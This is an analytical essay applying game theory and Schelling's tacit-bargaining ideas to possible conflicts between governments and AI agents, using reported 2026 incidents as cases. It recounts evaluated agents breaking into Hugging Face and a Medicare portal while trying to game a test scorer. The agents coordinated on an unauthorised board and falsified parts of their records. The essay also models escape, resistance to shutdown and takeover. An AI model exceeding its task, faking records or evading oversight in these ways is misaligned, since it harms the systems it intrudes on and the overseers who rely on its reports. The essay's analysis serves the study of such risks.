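In the Amsterdam and Nottingham games, partners had identical interests and only needed to settle on the same answer, whereas enemies also care which answer it is. Schelling tried a few puzzles in which the players' preferences conflicted in this way. In one, player A received $3 and player B $2 if both chose heads, and the amounts were reversed if both chose tails. If their choices differed, neither got anything. Heads was again the more common choice, picked by 16 of 22 A's and 15 of 22 B's, although B would have preferred tails. In another puzzle, two commanders had to occupy as much of a map as they could without meeting. The map had a river, and fourteen people on each side drew their line exactly along it. Those who ignored the river drew almost as many different lines as there were people.

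Later experiments suggest that people are not always so willing to accept a worse deal. In *Focal Points and Payoff Information*, players who knew only their own payoffs could not ignore them, even though this information did not help them coordinate, and cues unrelated to the payoffs helped them little. Such cues helped more when players had no exact information about payoffs, but less than when there was no conflict of interest. A government and a group of AI agents would probably resemble the players who knew only their own payoffs, because each would know how much a limit hurt its own interests but could only guess how much it hurt the other's.

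Aharon and colleagues did test one game with partly opposed interests, called the Bargaining Table. Two players, blue and orange, have positions on a nine-by-nine board with disks on it, each worth a certain amount. Without communicating, each player assigns every disk to blue or orange. If a disk is worth 10 and both assign it to blue, blue gets 10 and orange gets nothing. If they disagree, each loses 2, or 20 percent of the disk's value. Orange would like the disk but does better by giving it up if blue is going to claim it. The players' positions provide a possible focal point, since each player can take the disks nearest to it.

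The human moves came from an earlier experiment with 93 university students. Over the whole set of games, two human players earned about 51 points between them. When the larger GPT-oss model played blue, it earned 29 points and the human 32, for a total of about 61. The model played much like a player that always gives each disk to the nearer side. Model size affected the results more than reasoning time did. Under the standard instructions, the smaller GPT-oss model earned as much as the larger one but left its human partner with about 19 points instead of 32.

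This is better evidence about restraint than the word lists, because the model was playing against human choices and gave up disks that it could have claimed. But a blue player that claimed every disk would have earned more, about 37 points against the same people, and left them with a loss of 11. The people had made their moves in advance, so they couldn't punish it. If both players had claimed everything, each would have lost about 21.

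When instructed to maximise its own payoff, the model kept to nearly the same pattern and earned slightly less than before. It may have expected people to fight for the disks near them, or it may not have noticed that claiming more disks would earn it more. Neither explanation should reassure a government much, because a more capable system might notice. The Bargaining Table also leaves out most of what makes a war hard to limit, since the players were not trying to eliminate each other and had no reason to fear each other's next move.

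If the AI side wanted a limit, its better knowledge of people could help. In a version of Schelling's puzzle about two parachutists trying to meet, one player knew where both had landed and the other knew only his own position. Nearly all the informed players walked the whole way, because their partners could not find them. AI agents that have read most of what people have written about war may be in a similar position. They can work out that people will look for a line at the first death, while the government may have no idea what line would occur to the agents. The agents would then have to do the adjusting, and the limits would tend to be ones that people already recognise. But the informed parachutists walked because they wanted to be rescued. Agents with the same knowledge but no interest in a limit could instead work out how far they could go before people noticed.

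## Could either side tell that a line had been crossed?

A red line works only if the side that drew it can detect a breach, identify who committed it, judge whether it was intentional, and respond in a way that the other side connects to the breach.

Suppose a government succeeds at each of these steps four times in five, provided the earlier ones have gone well. A breach then meets a recognisable reprisal with probability 0.8 × 0.8 × 0.8 × 0.8, or about 0.41. If the agents gain 10 units from a breach, a reprisal that was certain to come would deter them if they lost slightly more than 10 units from it, but at these odds they have to lose more than 24. If the government also punishes the agents one time in five when they have kept to the limit, a breach raises their risk of punishment by only 0.21, and the loss has to be about 48. A government can make up for poor information with harsher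 reprisals, but these also do more damage when they are mistaken.

### Two intrusions in 2026

In the summer of 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was evaluating broke into computers belonging to Hugging Face, an American company that hosts AI models and data, and to Services Australia, which runs Medicare, Australia's public health insurance scheme. The dates below come from OpenAI's *Hugging Face Incident Technical Report* (2026) and from Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026), which draws on emails that the Australian government tabled in parliament. The Medicare dates are in Australian time.

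| | Hugging Face | Medicare statistics portal |
|---|---|---|
| Agents got in | 11–13 July | 19 June |
| Victim knew of an intrusion | By 16 July | 11 September |
| OpenAI knew its agents were probably involved | 20 July | By 12 August |
| OpenAI told the victim | 20 July | 10 September |

OpenAI traced the Hugging Face attack to its own agents a week after the attack ended. It told the Australian government about the Medicare intrusion after nearly twelve weeks, by emailing an address for tips from the public. Staff opened the email the next day, and the Prime Minister's office learned of it nine days after OpenAI sent it.

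Neither incident was part of a conflict. According to *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) by METR, a research organisation that evaluates AI systems, the attack on Hugging Face seemed mainly aimed at finding out how a test's automatic scorer worked. METR reports no bargaining motive. The agents were not trying to win concessions, so the incidents are evidence about whether people can see a breach, not about whether AI agents would hold back for fear of retaliation. METR's evidence is also limited because its investigators spent six days at OpenAI, and OpenAI set the period they could examine.

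### Noticing the breach

A power cut across a city is hard to miss, but copying files or taking over a spare server can leave everything working as before. Information Age's *OpenAI grilled over rogue agents by Australian inquiry* reports that Jason Kwon, OpenAI's chief strategy officer, agreed that the Medicare breach "might not have been discovered" without the company's email. OpenAI found the breach only by reviewing billions of past agent runs after the Hugging Face attack. By October it was spending more than $500,000 a day on such reviews. In the imagined conflict, no developer would be monitoring the agents and ready to warn a ministry they had broken into.

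People can also see the signs of a breach without recognising it. On 27 June a monitoring tool alerted OpenAI to unusual activity by agents in a test, and on-call staff advised that there was no need to stop it. After another alert on 5 July, staff took a compromised system offline, but testing resumed two days later. The attack on Hugging Face began on 11 July. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) reports that the company missed or failed to act on several warnings, and OpenAI accepts that some early signals could have prompted an earlier response.

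Detection can improve quickly. KBC's *OpenAI admits response to Australian government hacks ‘not good enough’* reports that after OpenAI began monitoring its training in real time, it alerted the state government of New South Wales to another intrusion within 48 hours. OpenAI can do this because the agents run on its own machines, but a government couldn't monitor agents that had escaped their developer in the same way. A government might also react to a breach that never happened, as the United States probably did in the Gulf of Tonkin in August 1964.

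### Tracing it to someone

On 17 July, the day after Hugging Face disclosed the intrusion, OpenAI contacted the company as an ordinary customer to ask whether its own data were safe. Two days later, an alert about other activity on OpenAI's own systems, which had played no part in the attack, led to the answer. Investigators following up the alert found stolen login details that Hugging Face had already replaced. The two companies made the connection because the agents had also caused trouble at OpenAI and because both sides were willing to share information, which enemies would be much less willing to do.

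To enforce a limit, investigators have to trace a violation past the machines to a party that can decide to hold back. Hammond, Chan and colleagues (2025) point out in *Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI* that developers can easily copy AI systems, and that groups of agents may develop goals that nobody can ascribe to any one member. About 700 of the roughly 1,200 agents that shared an unauthorised message board joined the attack on Hugging Face. Most ran on an unreleased model, but Greenblatt (2026), who took part in METR's investigation and summarised it, attributes roughly 5 percent of the activity to GPT-5.6 Sol, which OpenAI also offers to customers. Blaming GPT-5.6 Sol as a whole would mean blaming copies that were doing ordinary work for the public.

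Human involvement makes attacks harder to trace. Suppose a hospital loses its records during the conflict. The agents might have done it, or one agent might have acted against the wishes of the rest. They might have paid a person to do it. A criminal might have used a copy of the same model, or a foreign government that wants to widen the conflict might have done it and left traces that point to the agents. Copies of one model may work in much the same way whoever directs them, so the style of an attack could identify the model but not who gave the order.

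Goldstein imagines AI systems forming police forces and using cyberattacks to punish members that break their rules. A government could more easily hold such a group responsible for a breach, because the group could discipline the copy that committed it. But outsiders might mistake the group's cyberattack on its own members for another breach.

### Judging whether they meant it

Suppose that investigators do trace the loss of the hospital's records to one of the agents. The sensible reply depends on why it happened.

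| Cause | Sensible reply |
|---|---|
| The agent's software failed | Tell the group and repair the damage |
| The agent was doing a task and did not treat the hospital as off limits | Make the limit clearer |
| A person instructed it to attack | Find the person |
| The agent acted against the group's decision | Ask the group to restrain it |
| The group decided to break the limit | Retaliate, or threaten to |

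The hospital's staff would see the same blank screens in every case, but only the last case clearly calls for a reprisal. If most incidents have other causes, even good investigators will often wrongly accuse the group. Suppose 10 in 1,000 incidents are deliberate breaches, and investigators correctly judge 90 percent of the deliberate incidents and 90 percent of the rest. They will identify 9 of the 10 deliberate breaches but also call 99 of the other 990 incidents deliberate, so only 9 of their 108 accusations, or one in twelve, will be right.

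These figures are invented, but unintended incidents are not rare. OpenAI has told more than 100 organisations about security incidents involving its agents. The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root-cause investigations* reports 44 cases METR documented in which agents from major developers defied their users' intentions, broke out of test environments or faked results.

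The word "accidental" can be awkward, as the Medicare case shows. Someone had asked the agent to research medical spending. After failing to get non-public data from another Australian agency, it turned to the Medicare portal and got in. The Straits Times' *OpenAI contrite at Australian inquiry on breaches* reports that Kwon called the breach accidental. That fairly describes OpenAI's part, since nobody there intended it. But the agent entered the portal deliberately to fetch data for its task, perhaps without any regard for how Australians would see it. By the distinction drawn earlier, the same act was accidental for the company and closer to inadvertent for the agent.

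Views of the Hugging Face agents' intentions changed as evidence came in. In July, Fortune (2026) suggested that the models might not have thought they were cheating. METR later found that agents joined the attack although they recognised that it was outside their assigned tasks. Agents had also falsified small parts of about 7 percent of the records METR examined. Greenblatt writes that the agents only rarely seemed motivated to deceive people, and most of their efforts to disguise their actions were aimed at the automatic scorer. In a war, investigators would naturally take such falsification for an attempt to hide something from the enemy.

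METR could reach these conclusions because it had about 1,300 records that included the agents' reasoning. A government at war with AI agents probably couldn't read their reasoning, and even METR had to leave much of the analysis to AI systems it describes as often unreliable.

Investigators could not rerun the U-30 captain's decision to attack the *Athenia*, but they can sometimes rerun an AI system. METR wants outside experts to be able to run the models involved in serious incidents and study their training data. Investigators with a copy of the agent's model could recreate the situation many times and count how often it attacked the hospital. If it did so in most trials without instructions from the group, they would have reason to suspect that the attack came from the model's general tendencies rather than a decision to escalate. However, the copy might behave differently if it recognised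 the test, and the agents might since have changed the model they run on.

### Answering so that the other side understands

Schelling observed that enemies tend to respond to a provocation in kind, which helps the offender see what the response is for. A long delay makes that connection harder to see. If the government froze the agents' money in late September because of an intrusion in June, the agents would probably look for the cause in something they did in September.

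A response may also reach the wrong copies. Many of the agents' runs stopped early on 12 July, eight days before OpenAI traced the attack, so nothing OpenAI did afterwards could affect them. OpenAI later shut down work on the whole family of models mainly responsible, and on models derived from it, and moved the stored versions to restricted storage. OpenAI had good safety reasons to apply these measures widely, but they would have been confusing as a signal to an adversary because they affected versions that had no part in the attack. A copy with no record of July could not connect its confinement with anything it had done.

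The agents might share a memory, which would help. The government could also explain its reprisals in a message, since tacit bargaining does not prevent the two sides from talking. The agents would have to decide whether to believe the explanation, and they would have their own trouble reading the government.

### What the AI side could see

AI agents could learn a lot about human intentions from laws, speeches and news reports and still misjudge them. The agents in the Hugging Face case had read the research paper describing their test and concluded that the scorer would check how they found their answers. As METR understands it, OpenAI had not included that check. Much of the agents' joint effort went into getting round the check they expected, and the attack on Hugging Face grew out of that work.

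The agents might also treat the government as a single well-informed opponent. If they sent a warning to a public inbox and nothing changed for a week, they could conclude that ministers had read it and decided to ignore it. In the Medicare case, the Prime Minister's office would not yet have known about the email. By contrast, Zhou Enlai's 1950 warning reached Washington, where officials dismissed it.

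Ordinary actions by people might look like attacks, depending on what the agents act to protect:

- Shutdown. A site may go dark because of maintenance, an unpaid bill or a government order. METR does not know why so many runs stopped at about the same time on 12 July. Agents with less information than METR could easily take such a stoppage for a first strike.
- Retraining. A developer may change a model to correct a fault. Agents that act to preserve their present goals might count the change as a loss comparable to deletion, particularly if the changed copies then worked for the government.
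- Tests. Developers put AI systems into staged situations to see how they behave. If a test simulates a shutdown, an agent that takes it for real may fight back. An agent that has been through many tests may make the opposite mistake and dismiss a real warning as another exercise.

Human enemies have had trouble with tests too. In November 1983 NATO rehearsed the release of nuclear weapons in an exercise called Able Archer 83, and some Soviet forces went on heightened alert. Historians still disagree about how much Soviet leaders feared that the exercise was cover for an attack. At least NATO and the Soviet Union had watched each other's exercises for decades. AI agents and a government would have no such record, and an agent might be unable to check whether the network it could see was real.

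### Red lines for developers and red lines for an adversary

In public debate about AI, a red line usually means a rule for people. The *Global Call for AI Red Lines* (2025), a campaign run by the French Center for AI Safety and The Future Society, defines red lines as prohibitions on AI uses or behaviours too dangerous to permit under any circumstances. Some of its examples restrict how people use AI, such as a ban on giving AI systems the authority to launch nuclear weapons. Others concern what AI systems may do but are still worded as bans on human conduct, such as a ban on developing and deploying systems that can replicate or significantly improve themselves without explicit human authorisation. The campaign expects a treaty, national governments and an international verification body to enforce these rules.

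A breach by a developer is easier to deal with than one by an AI adversary. Inspectors can examine a system before its release. The *Consensus Statement on Red Lines in Artificial Intelligence* from IDAIS, a series of meetings between scientists, would require developers to show convincingly that their systems will not cross the lines. Companies also have offices, licences and executives. When Australian politicians wanted an explanation of the Medicare breach, they questioned OpenAI, and they could hold it responsible without settling what the agent had meant to do.

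None of this helps once the adversary is the AI system itself. Agents that have escaped their developer will not submit to inspection, and they will respect a limit only if they recognise it and have a reason to respect it. A ban on developing systems that can copy themselves gives such agents no reason to stop at ten copies, because the developer had already broken the ban before the agents made their first copy. To restrain them, the government would need a different line, such as no copies outside certain sites, and would have to leave them something to lose if they crossed it.

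A rule that works well for developers can weaken an adversary's restraint. The *Global Call for AI Red Lines* includes a "termination principle", which would ban systems that people could not shut down immediately after losing control of them. It traces this principle to the 2018 Universal Guidelines for AI, which it says require developers to shut down any system over which they can no longer ensure meaningful human control. Agents already outside human control could conclude from that duty that people intend to shut them down however they behave, and would then have little to gain by sparing hospitals.

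Governments have not yet agreed on most of the lines meant to bind them. The campaign wanted an international agreement by the end of 2026. That November, UN talks on weapons that select and attack targets without human control ended with a decision to keep talking until 2028 (Los Angeles Times, *Nations agree to extend U.N. talks on AI killer robots*, 2026). Three days later, UN Secretary-General António Guterres asked countries to develop a global framework for AI risks within a year (Euronews, *UN chief urges nations to establish AI safety safeguards within a year*, 2026). Until they do, one government might punish an intrusion that another overlooks, and AI agents would then have trouble telling where the human side drew the line.

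## Would repeated dealings reward restraint?

A government that responds recognisably to only two breaches in five needs harsh reprisals if each breach is a separate event. It may not need them if the two sides expect to keep dealing with each other, because a side that breaks a limit then also risks losing the other side's future restraint.

### The arithmetic of tit for tat

Around 1980 Axelrod invited game theorists to submit computer programs that would play the prisoner's dilemma against each other many times. The simplest entry, tit for tat, cooperates in the first round and then copies its opponent's previous move. It won, and it won again in a second, larger tournament. Baumann (2022) reports in *Cooperative Artificial Intelligence* that later research found other strategies that can compete with tit for tat. More forgiving versions can beat it because they keep a single betrayal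 from setting off a long run of reprisals.

In the version of the limited-war game that is a prisoner's dilemma, mutual restraint gives each side 0.4 and total war gives each 0.1, while a betrayer gets 0.5 and its victim nothing. Suppose the game lasts many rounds, and each side holds back until the other betrays it, then goes all out from then on. A betrayer gains 0.1 at once but loses 0.3 in each later round.

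Whether the betrayal is worthwhile depends on the discount factor, δ, which is the value of a payoff in the next round as a fraction of the same payoff now. It reflects both impatience and the chance that there will be no next round. Lasting restraint is worth 0.4/(1 − δ) and betrayal is worth 0.5 + 0.1δ/(1 − δ), so restraint is at least as good if δ is 0.25 or more. A perfectly patient side would therefore do at least as well by holding back even if it saw only a one in four chance of another round.

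Slow detection makes the condition much stricter. If a betrayal goes unnoticed for four rounds, the betrayer collects 0.5 four times before the other side responds, and δ has to be at least about 0.71. In general, restraint holds if

δᵏ ≥ (betrayal − restraint) / (betrayal − total war),

where k is the number of rounds before the other side responds. The left side is how much the first round of retaliation matters to the betrayer today, and in this example it has to be at least a quarter. OpenAI took nearly twelve weeks to tell the Australian government about the Medicare intrusion. If a round lasts a week, a betrayal that stayed hidden that long would require a δ of about 0.89. A side that put the chance of the whole relationship ending at more than 11 percent a week would do better to betray.

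Mistakes also lower payoffs under strict tit for tat. If one side wrongly thinks the other has betrayed it, they take turns betraying each other, and each averages 0.25 a round instead of 0.4. Forgiving some betrayals avoids this. A betrayer gains 0.1 from one betrayal and loses 0.4 in a round of punishment, so punishing just over one betrayal in four is enough to deter betrayal if future rounds count almost as much as the present one. But a government that can answer only 41 percent of betrayals would have to punish about 61 percent of those, which leaves it less room to give the agents the benefit of the doubt.

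Repeated dealings make restraint possible but do not guarantee it. If each side expects the other to go all out in every round, its best reply is still to do the same, however patient both sides are.

### Would the same player come back?

Soldiers in the quiet trenches faced the same enemy unit for weeks, but it is less clear what would count as meeting the same AI system again.

*AI Rights for Human Safety* (Salib and Goldstein, 2026) points out that software companies routinely replace old versions of their products. Salib and Goldstein expect AI companies to be especially keen to replace a system with the wrong goals, since one whose goals overlap 40 percent with its owner's is worth much less than one with an 80 percent overlap. If the old model cares only about what it does itself, replacement ends its dealings with humans. If its successor will pursue the same goals, the old model may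 treat the successor's future as its own. But a developer that replaces a model because of its goals is trying to change them, so the systems whose restraint matters most would have the least reason to value future dealings.

Salib and Goldstein treat copies that run at the same time as one player if they have identical goals and can coordinate. But a copy that has no record of another copy's breach might retaliate against the reprisal, the kind of mistake that traps two tit-for-tat players in a cycle of retaliation. Tit for tat only requires each player to know what the other did last time, so a simple shared log would be enough if the copies could trust it. They might be wrong to trust it, since the agents that attacked Hugging Face had falsified small parts of some of their own records.

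If the AI side consists of many independent systems, each has less reason to hold back. Suppose there are ten, and the government can't tell which one broke a limit, so it retaliates against all of them. The offender keeps the whole 0.1 gain but bears only a tenth of the 0.3 loss. Restraint requires a δ of at least 0.1/(0.1 + 0.03), or about 0.77, even if the government notices at once. With a hundred systems, the minimum is 0.97. The group would need some way to restrain its own members, or the government would need to identify the offender.

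Reputation can replace direct experience. Baumann explains that parties that others are watching have a reason to cooperate even with someone they will never meet again, but only if reputations are accurate and widely known. AI systems have an advantage here because copies of one model behave more alike than two people do, so people who watch one copy learn something about the rest. But a developer can change a model without changing its name, and a system could pretend to be a more trustworthy one.

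The human side also changes. In 2015 Iran agreed with the United States and five other powers to limit its nuclear programme. Three years later a new president, Donald Trump, withdrew the United States from the agreement, although international inspectors had repeatedly reported that Iran was complying. A group of AI agents might reasonably expect a government's promise to last only until the next election. Laws change more slowly than ministers, which is one reason Salib and Goldstein look to law.

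Human governments could have a reason to care about the longer term, because their conduct becomes public and later AI models may learn about it from their training data. If a government promised to store a group of agents and then deleted them, it might gain in the short run but find the next group less willing to settle. This would matter only to leaders who expected to face another group, or who cared about the people who would.

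### What does a system facing shutdown have to lose?

Salib and Goldstein think threats are useless against an AI system that already expects shutdown or reprogramming. They cite the economist George Stigler's point that no further penalty can deter a criminal who already faces execution.

A system that expects to be shut down next month may still have something to lose. It has a month of running time left, and perhaps unfinished work. It may also act to protect other copies of itself, or care whether its developer stores or deletes it. A government could threaten any of these. If the system cares about none of them, its discount factor δ is effectively zero, and it would break a limit for any gain.

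A fixed end date undermines restraint. If the government permits AI agents to run for exactly one year, then in the last week neither side has any future restraint to protect. Both can foresee this, so the second-to-last week is no safer, and by the same reasoning the arrangement may unravel back to the start. Game theorists call this reasoning backward induction. A permit that the government renewed every month, with no agreed final month, would avoid the problem as long as the agents thought renewal likely enough.

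Salib and Goldstein model a law that protects AI systems from the worst treatment, such as deletion, but lets people keep them working for human ends. The AI can obey or attack, and people can exploit the AI or leave it alone. If the AI obeys and people exploit it, the AI's payoff is 1,500 and people's is 3,500. Neither side would gain by changing course, since the AI would get 1,000 by attacking and people would get 3,000 by leaving it alone.

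Small changes to the payoffs destroy this arrangement. It works because the two sides share 5,000, which is enough for the AI to have more than 1,000 and people to have more than 3,000. If they had only 3,999 to share, no division would satisfy both. Any protection the AI gains also leaves people worse off, so the agents would have reason to doubt that such a promise would last.

### If one victory settles everything

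The repeated game assumes that both sides survive a betrayal. That assumption holds for an interruption of services or a frozen account, but not for an attack that destroys the other side, because the victim cannot punish the attacker in later rounds.

Suppose a surprise attack always succeeds, and the winner gets 0.5 in every round from then on. Attacking is then better than the 0.4 a round from restraint for any δ, so patience doesn't help. If the attack instead succeeds with probability s and otherwise leads to endless total war at 0.1 a round, it is worth 0.5s + 0.1(1 − s) a round, which is less than 0.4 if s is below 0.75. Restraint then depends on how likely a surprise attack is to succeed, so each side's ability to survive a first strike matters more than how quickly it can retaliate.

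This also limits how well the prospect of future dealings can restrain escalation. It can discourage small breaches that leave both sides intact, but it has the least effect when the stakes are highest, because a side that expects to win outright does not expect to need its opponent's goodwill afterwards.

### Trade instead of a truce

Goldstein and Salib, a law professor at the University of Houston, propose solving the problem by making peace worth more than victory. They begin with a one-off contest between an AI and humanity, listing the AI's payoffs first.

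| | Humans leave the AI alone | Humans attack |
|---|---|---|
| The AI leaves humans alone | 3,000, 3,000 | 0, 5,000 |
| The AI attacks | 5,000, 0 | 1,000, 1,000 |

Salib and Goldstein model the conflict as a prisoner's dilemma, partly because that is the hardest game to escape, though they acknowledge that it could instead be a stag hunt or a game of chicken. An attack in this game is final. Their payoffs assume that an unanswered attack is worth more than peace. That may be wrong for an AI that needs people to run its power stations, but one side's temptation to attack is enough to start a war, as in the limited-war game.

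A contract not to attack each other couldn't be enforced, because if one side destroyed the other, there would be no working court and perhaps nobody left to sue. Courts can enforce smaller, ordinary trades, such as an AI designing a vaccine in return for computing time. In Salib and Goldstein's model of trade without enforcement, each trader gets 3 if both deliver and 1 if neither does. If only one delivers, the cheat gets 5 and the victim 0. If the victim can sue, cheating brings only 2, so both deliver. Salib and Goldstein therefore want AI systems to have the rights to make contracts, own property and sue for damage.

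Repetition can keep traders honest even without a court. Under the condition given earlier, this works if the next trade is worth at least half as much as the present one, since (5 − 3)/(5 − 1) = 0.5. Salib and Goldstein accept that informal arrangements work in small communities whose members deal with each other often, but they think a large economy of humans and AI systems, in which many traders would be strangers, would need formal law.

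Trade changes the larger contest because people and AI systems can trade repeatedly, while either side can win a final victory only once. At 3 a trade, 1,667 trades are worth 5,001, slightly more than a successful attack. Salib and Goldstein leave out discounting, which they say would only raise the number of trades needed, but no number is enough if the future counts too little. If each trade is valued at δ times the one before it, an endless series is worth 3/(1 − δ), so δ has to be at least 0.9994 for trade to match an attack. With one trade a day, the AI can value next year's trades up to about 20 percent less than this year's and still do as well by trading. With one a week, the limit is about 3 percent.

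Few AI systems today could expect that much security. If the AI sees a one in a thousand chance of permanent shutdown before each trade, the whole series is worth 3,000 to it, less than the 5,000 from a successful attack. Contract rights are therefore worth little to an AI without a dependable right not to be destroyed, which Salib and Goldstein include in the right to sue.

The model's accounting also makes peace look safer than it is, because an attacker ends up with 5,000 in total, however much it had already earned. If it could keep its earlier earnings, it would compare the attack only with the trades still to come. To stay peaceful, it would need to expect at least another 1,667 trades at every point, so a foreseeable end to trade would bring back the end problem.

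Even when trade is worth more than victory, the new game is a stag hunt, so each side should trade only if it is confident enough that the other will too. A side that trades while the other attacks gets nothing. If the whole series of trades is worth 5,001, each side needs to be 99.9 percent sure that the other will trade. At 6,000 (2,000 trades), it needs to be 50 percent sure, and at 10,000 only about 17 percent. Trade therefore has to be worth much more than victory for distrustful enemies to choose it safely. Salib and Goldstein think the gains would be far larger, and that giving AI systems these rights would signal that people meant to trade.

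Some evidence from human affairs links trade with peace. Indian cities where Hindus and Muslims historically traded with each other have less conflict between the two groups today. In a randomised experiment, Israelis given the chance to trade Israeli and Palestinian shares became more likely to vote for peace. A 1999 survey of the research found about twice as many studies linking trade with peace as with conflict. But Britain and Germany were major trading partners when they went to war in 1914, and none of this evidence involves a trading partner that might one day be able to do without the other.

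### When trade is not enough

Salib and Goldstein exclude AI systems so powerful that they could reliably overpower humanity, since rights would not restrain them. But they expect this group to be small, because of comparative advantage. Suppose an AI could earn 100 an hour doing research, and could do a maintenance job at a power station in one hour that would take a person ten. If the person charges 5 an hour, the AI pays 50 for the job and saves an hour worth 100. The AI gains from the trade even though it does the job ten times faster. Salib and Goldstein add that this no longer holds if the AI runs short of something people need to live, such as energy, because keeping people alive could then cost more than their work was worth.

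Mohseni (2026), in *Human-AI Mutualism Is Unstable Under Capability Asymmetry*, replies that some gain from trade is not enough. In his model, an AI that doesn't care about people gives them resources only to keep them working. If it could produce 95 percent of its full output without them, it would give them at most 5 percent of all resources in exchange for their cooperation. That share might be plenty if technology made resources go much further, or it might leave people worse off than before AI existed. A strong AI could also get people to accept a poor deal without any fighting, because the deal only has to be better for them than no deal, and the AI could make having no deal very bad. Trade might therefore keep the conflict contained on terms that few people would accept today.

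In Salib and Goldstein's figures, the AI earns 3 per trade. If it needed people less and earned only 0.3, it would have to make about 16,700 trades to gain as much as it would from a successful attack. Mohseni argues that an AI that no longer depended on people would gain nothing from trade. Its only reason to keep its contracts would then be the losses people could still impose on it. An AI's move towards that point raises a separate problem, because both sides can see it coming.

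Mohseni also drops the assumption that there is only one AI player. He supposes that variants of AI systems multiply in proportion to the resources they keep. If caring variants leave 10 percent of their resources for people, they grow more slowly than variants that leave nothing. If monitors catch half of the selfish variants and confiscate a tenth of their resources, selfish variants lose an average of 5 percent and still spread. If the monitors confiscate 40 percent, the average loss is 20 percent, and selfish variants die out. But if the monitors are drawn from the AI population, they catch a smaller share of offenders as selfish variants become more common. With these figures, selfish variants take over once they make up more than half of the population. So a government might reach a settlement with a group of agents that intends to honour it, and face a different group a year later.

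The human players also have differing interests. Mohseni shows that if an AI can buy what it needs from any of several similar groups of people, they undercut each other until none does better than it would without a deal. Only someone who controls a bottleneck, such as the supply of advanced chips, can bargain for more. The company that made those chips might have strong reason to keep the peace, while people with nothing to sell the AI would gain little from it. Salib and Goldstein point to a similar split over shutdown. An AI company benefits from replacing a troublesome system, but most of the people exposed to retaliation don't work there. The company could therefore find it worthwhile to end a truce that the rest of humanity would rather keep.

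## Can limits last while one side keeps growing stronger?

Future dealings give each side a reason for restraint only if it expects the other to remain worth dealing with. If AI systems keep improving, a limit that suits both sides this year may suit only the humans next year, and both sides can foresee this. Powell (2006), in *War as a Commitment Problem*, showed that a large, rapid shift in power can cause a war even if neither side is mistaken about anything.

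### Why the weakening side might fight first

Suppose the government and the AI agents divide a prize worth 1 in every round, and either side can start a war. The agents would have a 0.3 chance of winning a war in the first round and a 0.8 chance in any later round. War destroys 20 percent of the prize, and the winner keeps the rest in every round from then on.

If the humans fight at once, they can expect 0.7 × 0.8 = 0.56 a round. If they wait, they can get at most the whole prize in the first round. From then on, the agents can expect 0.8 × 0.8 = 0.64 a round from war and will reject any settlement that gives them less, so the humans can keep at most 0.36 a round.

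| Later rounds | Humans fight at once | Best peace humans can count on |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.12 | 1.36 |
| 2 | 1.68 | 1.72 |
| 3 | 2.24 | 2.08 |
| 10 | 6.16 | 4.60 |

With three or more later rounds, the humans do better by fighting at once, which is called preventive war. With exactly three, the agents can expect only 0.96 in total from a war in the first round, so they would like to dissuade the humans. If the agents gave up the whole first prize and promised the humans half of each later one, both sides would get more than from war (2.5 for the humans and 1.5 for the agents). But once the agents were strong, they could get 0.64 a round by fighting instead of 0.5, so the humans have no reason to believe the promise.

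Patience supported restraint in the repeated games described earlier, but here it favors war. If the rounds never end, the humans prefer war as long as they value each round more than about 0.69 times as much as the one before.

Better information does not solve this problem, and sometimes it makes war more likely. In Powell's reading of the 1930s, Britain and France kept making larger concessions to Germany while they were unsure what Hitler wanted. After he occupied what was left of Czechoslovakia, the British government grew more certain that it could not satisfy him and went to war. Powell also doubts that uncertainty can explain long civil wars, since the fighters know each other well after a few years. By the counts he cites, 70 of the 123 civil wars that began between 1945 and 1999 lasted at least five years, while the average war between states from 1816 to 1985 lasted about fifteen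 months. If Goldstein is right that a conflict with AI systems would resemble a civil war, the civil war figure is more relevant.

A government might prefer war even if the agents were not getting stronger. Powell points out that a state may fight to remove a threat because guarding against it forever would take more resources than fighting. Under the first round's conditions, a settlement that gave the humans 0.65 a round would be better than the 0.56 they expect from war. But if monitoring the agents reduced that by 0.1 a round, they would be left with 0.55, slightly less than they expect from war.

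### When a small war looks tempting

Patient humans who foresee one jump in the agents' power gain from preventive war if the jump raises the agents' expected return from war by more than war would destroy. In the example, the jump raises that return by 0.40 (from 0.24 to 0.64) and war destroys 0.20, so humans gain from preventive war. With the same losses from war, they would gain only if the jump raised the agents' chance of winning by more than 0.25.

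The result depends heavily on how destructive the war is. With the same jump, preventive war is no longer worthwhile if it would destroy a third or more of the prize. If it would destroy four fifths, the humans could expect only 0.14 a round from fighting at once but could keep up to 0.84 a round by waiting. So a total war is a poor way to prevent a power shift, and a government would be tempted to fight a preventive war mainly if it expected the war to stay small.

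That expectation could easily be wrong. The humans in the example are fighting to settle the matter for good, which is an unlimited aim in Stoker's sense, even if their means are limited. Agents who understood this would gain little by sparing the power grid. Confidence that a war will stay limited can therefore make an unlimited war more likely.

Preventive attacks between states have sometimes led to major wars and sometimes stayed limited. Some historians think Germany went to war in 1914 partly to stop Russia, whose army reforms were due to finish by 1917, from growing stronger. Israel's attack on an Iraqi nuclear reactor in 1981 was a single raid meant to destroy one source of future strength, not the Iraqi state. Iraq, which was already fighting Iran, did not attack Israel in return, but it then pursued nuclear weapons in secret. A government that bombed the agents' largest data centre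 might likewise push them to build up their strength in secret, particularly as software is easier to hide than a reactor.

Leventoğlu and Slantchev (2007), describing Powell's argument, explain that a first-strike advantage has much the same effect as a power shift, because a side that doesn't strike lets the advantage pass to its enemy.

### Why AI power might jump

Goldstein gives three reasons to expect power shifts between humans and AI systems. First, language models improve predictably as developers train them with more data and computing power, and developers have a financial motive to keep adding both. Second, some abilities have appeared suddenly as models grew. Third, AI systems may increasingly do the work of improving AI, so that each improvement speeds up the next.

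Steady improvement in skill can produce a jump in the chance of winning. Suppose the agents can win only if twenty steps in a row succeed. If they raise their reliability on each step from 94 to 99 percent, the chance that all twenty succeed rises from 29 to 82 percent, almost exactly the shift in the example. The same improvement would look unremarkable on a test that scored each step separately.

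Speed matters because the weaker side needs time to respond. Goldstein cites the political scientist Jack Levy, who argues that a rapid shift leaves a declining state less time to strengthen itself, find allies or come to terms with its rival. For a government, the speed of the agents' improvement matters relative to how fast ministers can agree on new terms. A government that can renegotiate every week can adjust during a six-month change, but one that needs a year to pass a law can't respond until the change is over.

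### What growth does to a tacit limit

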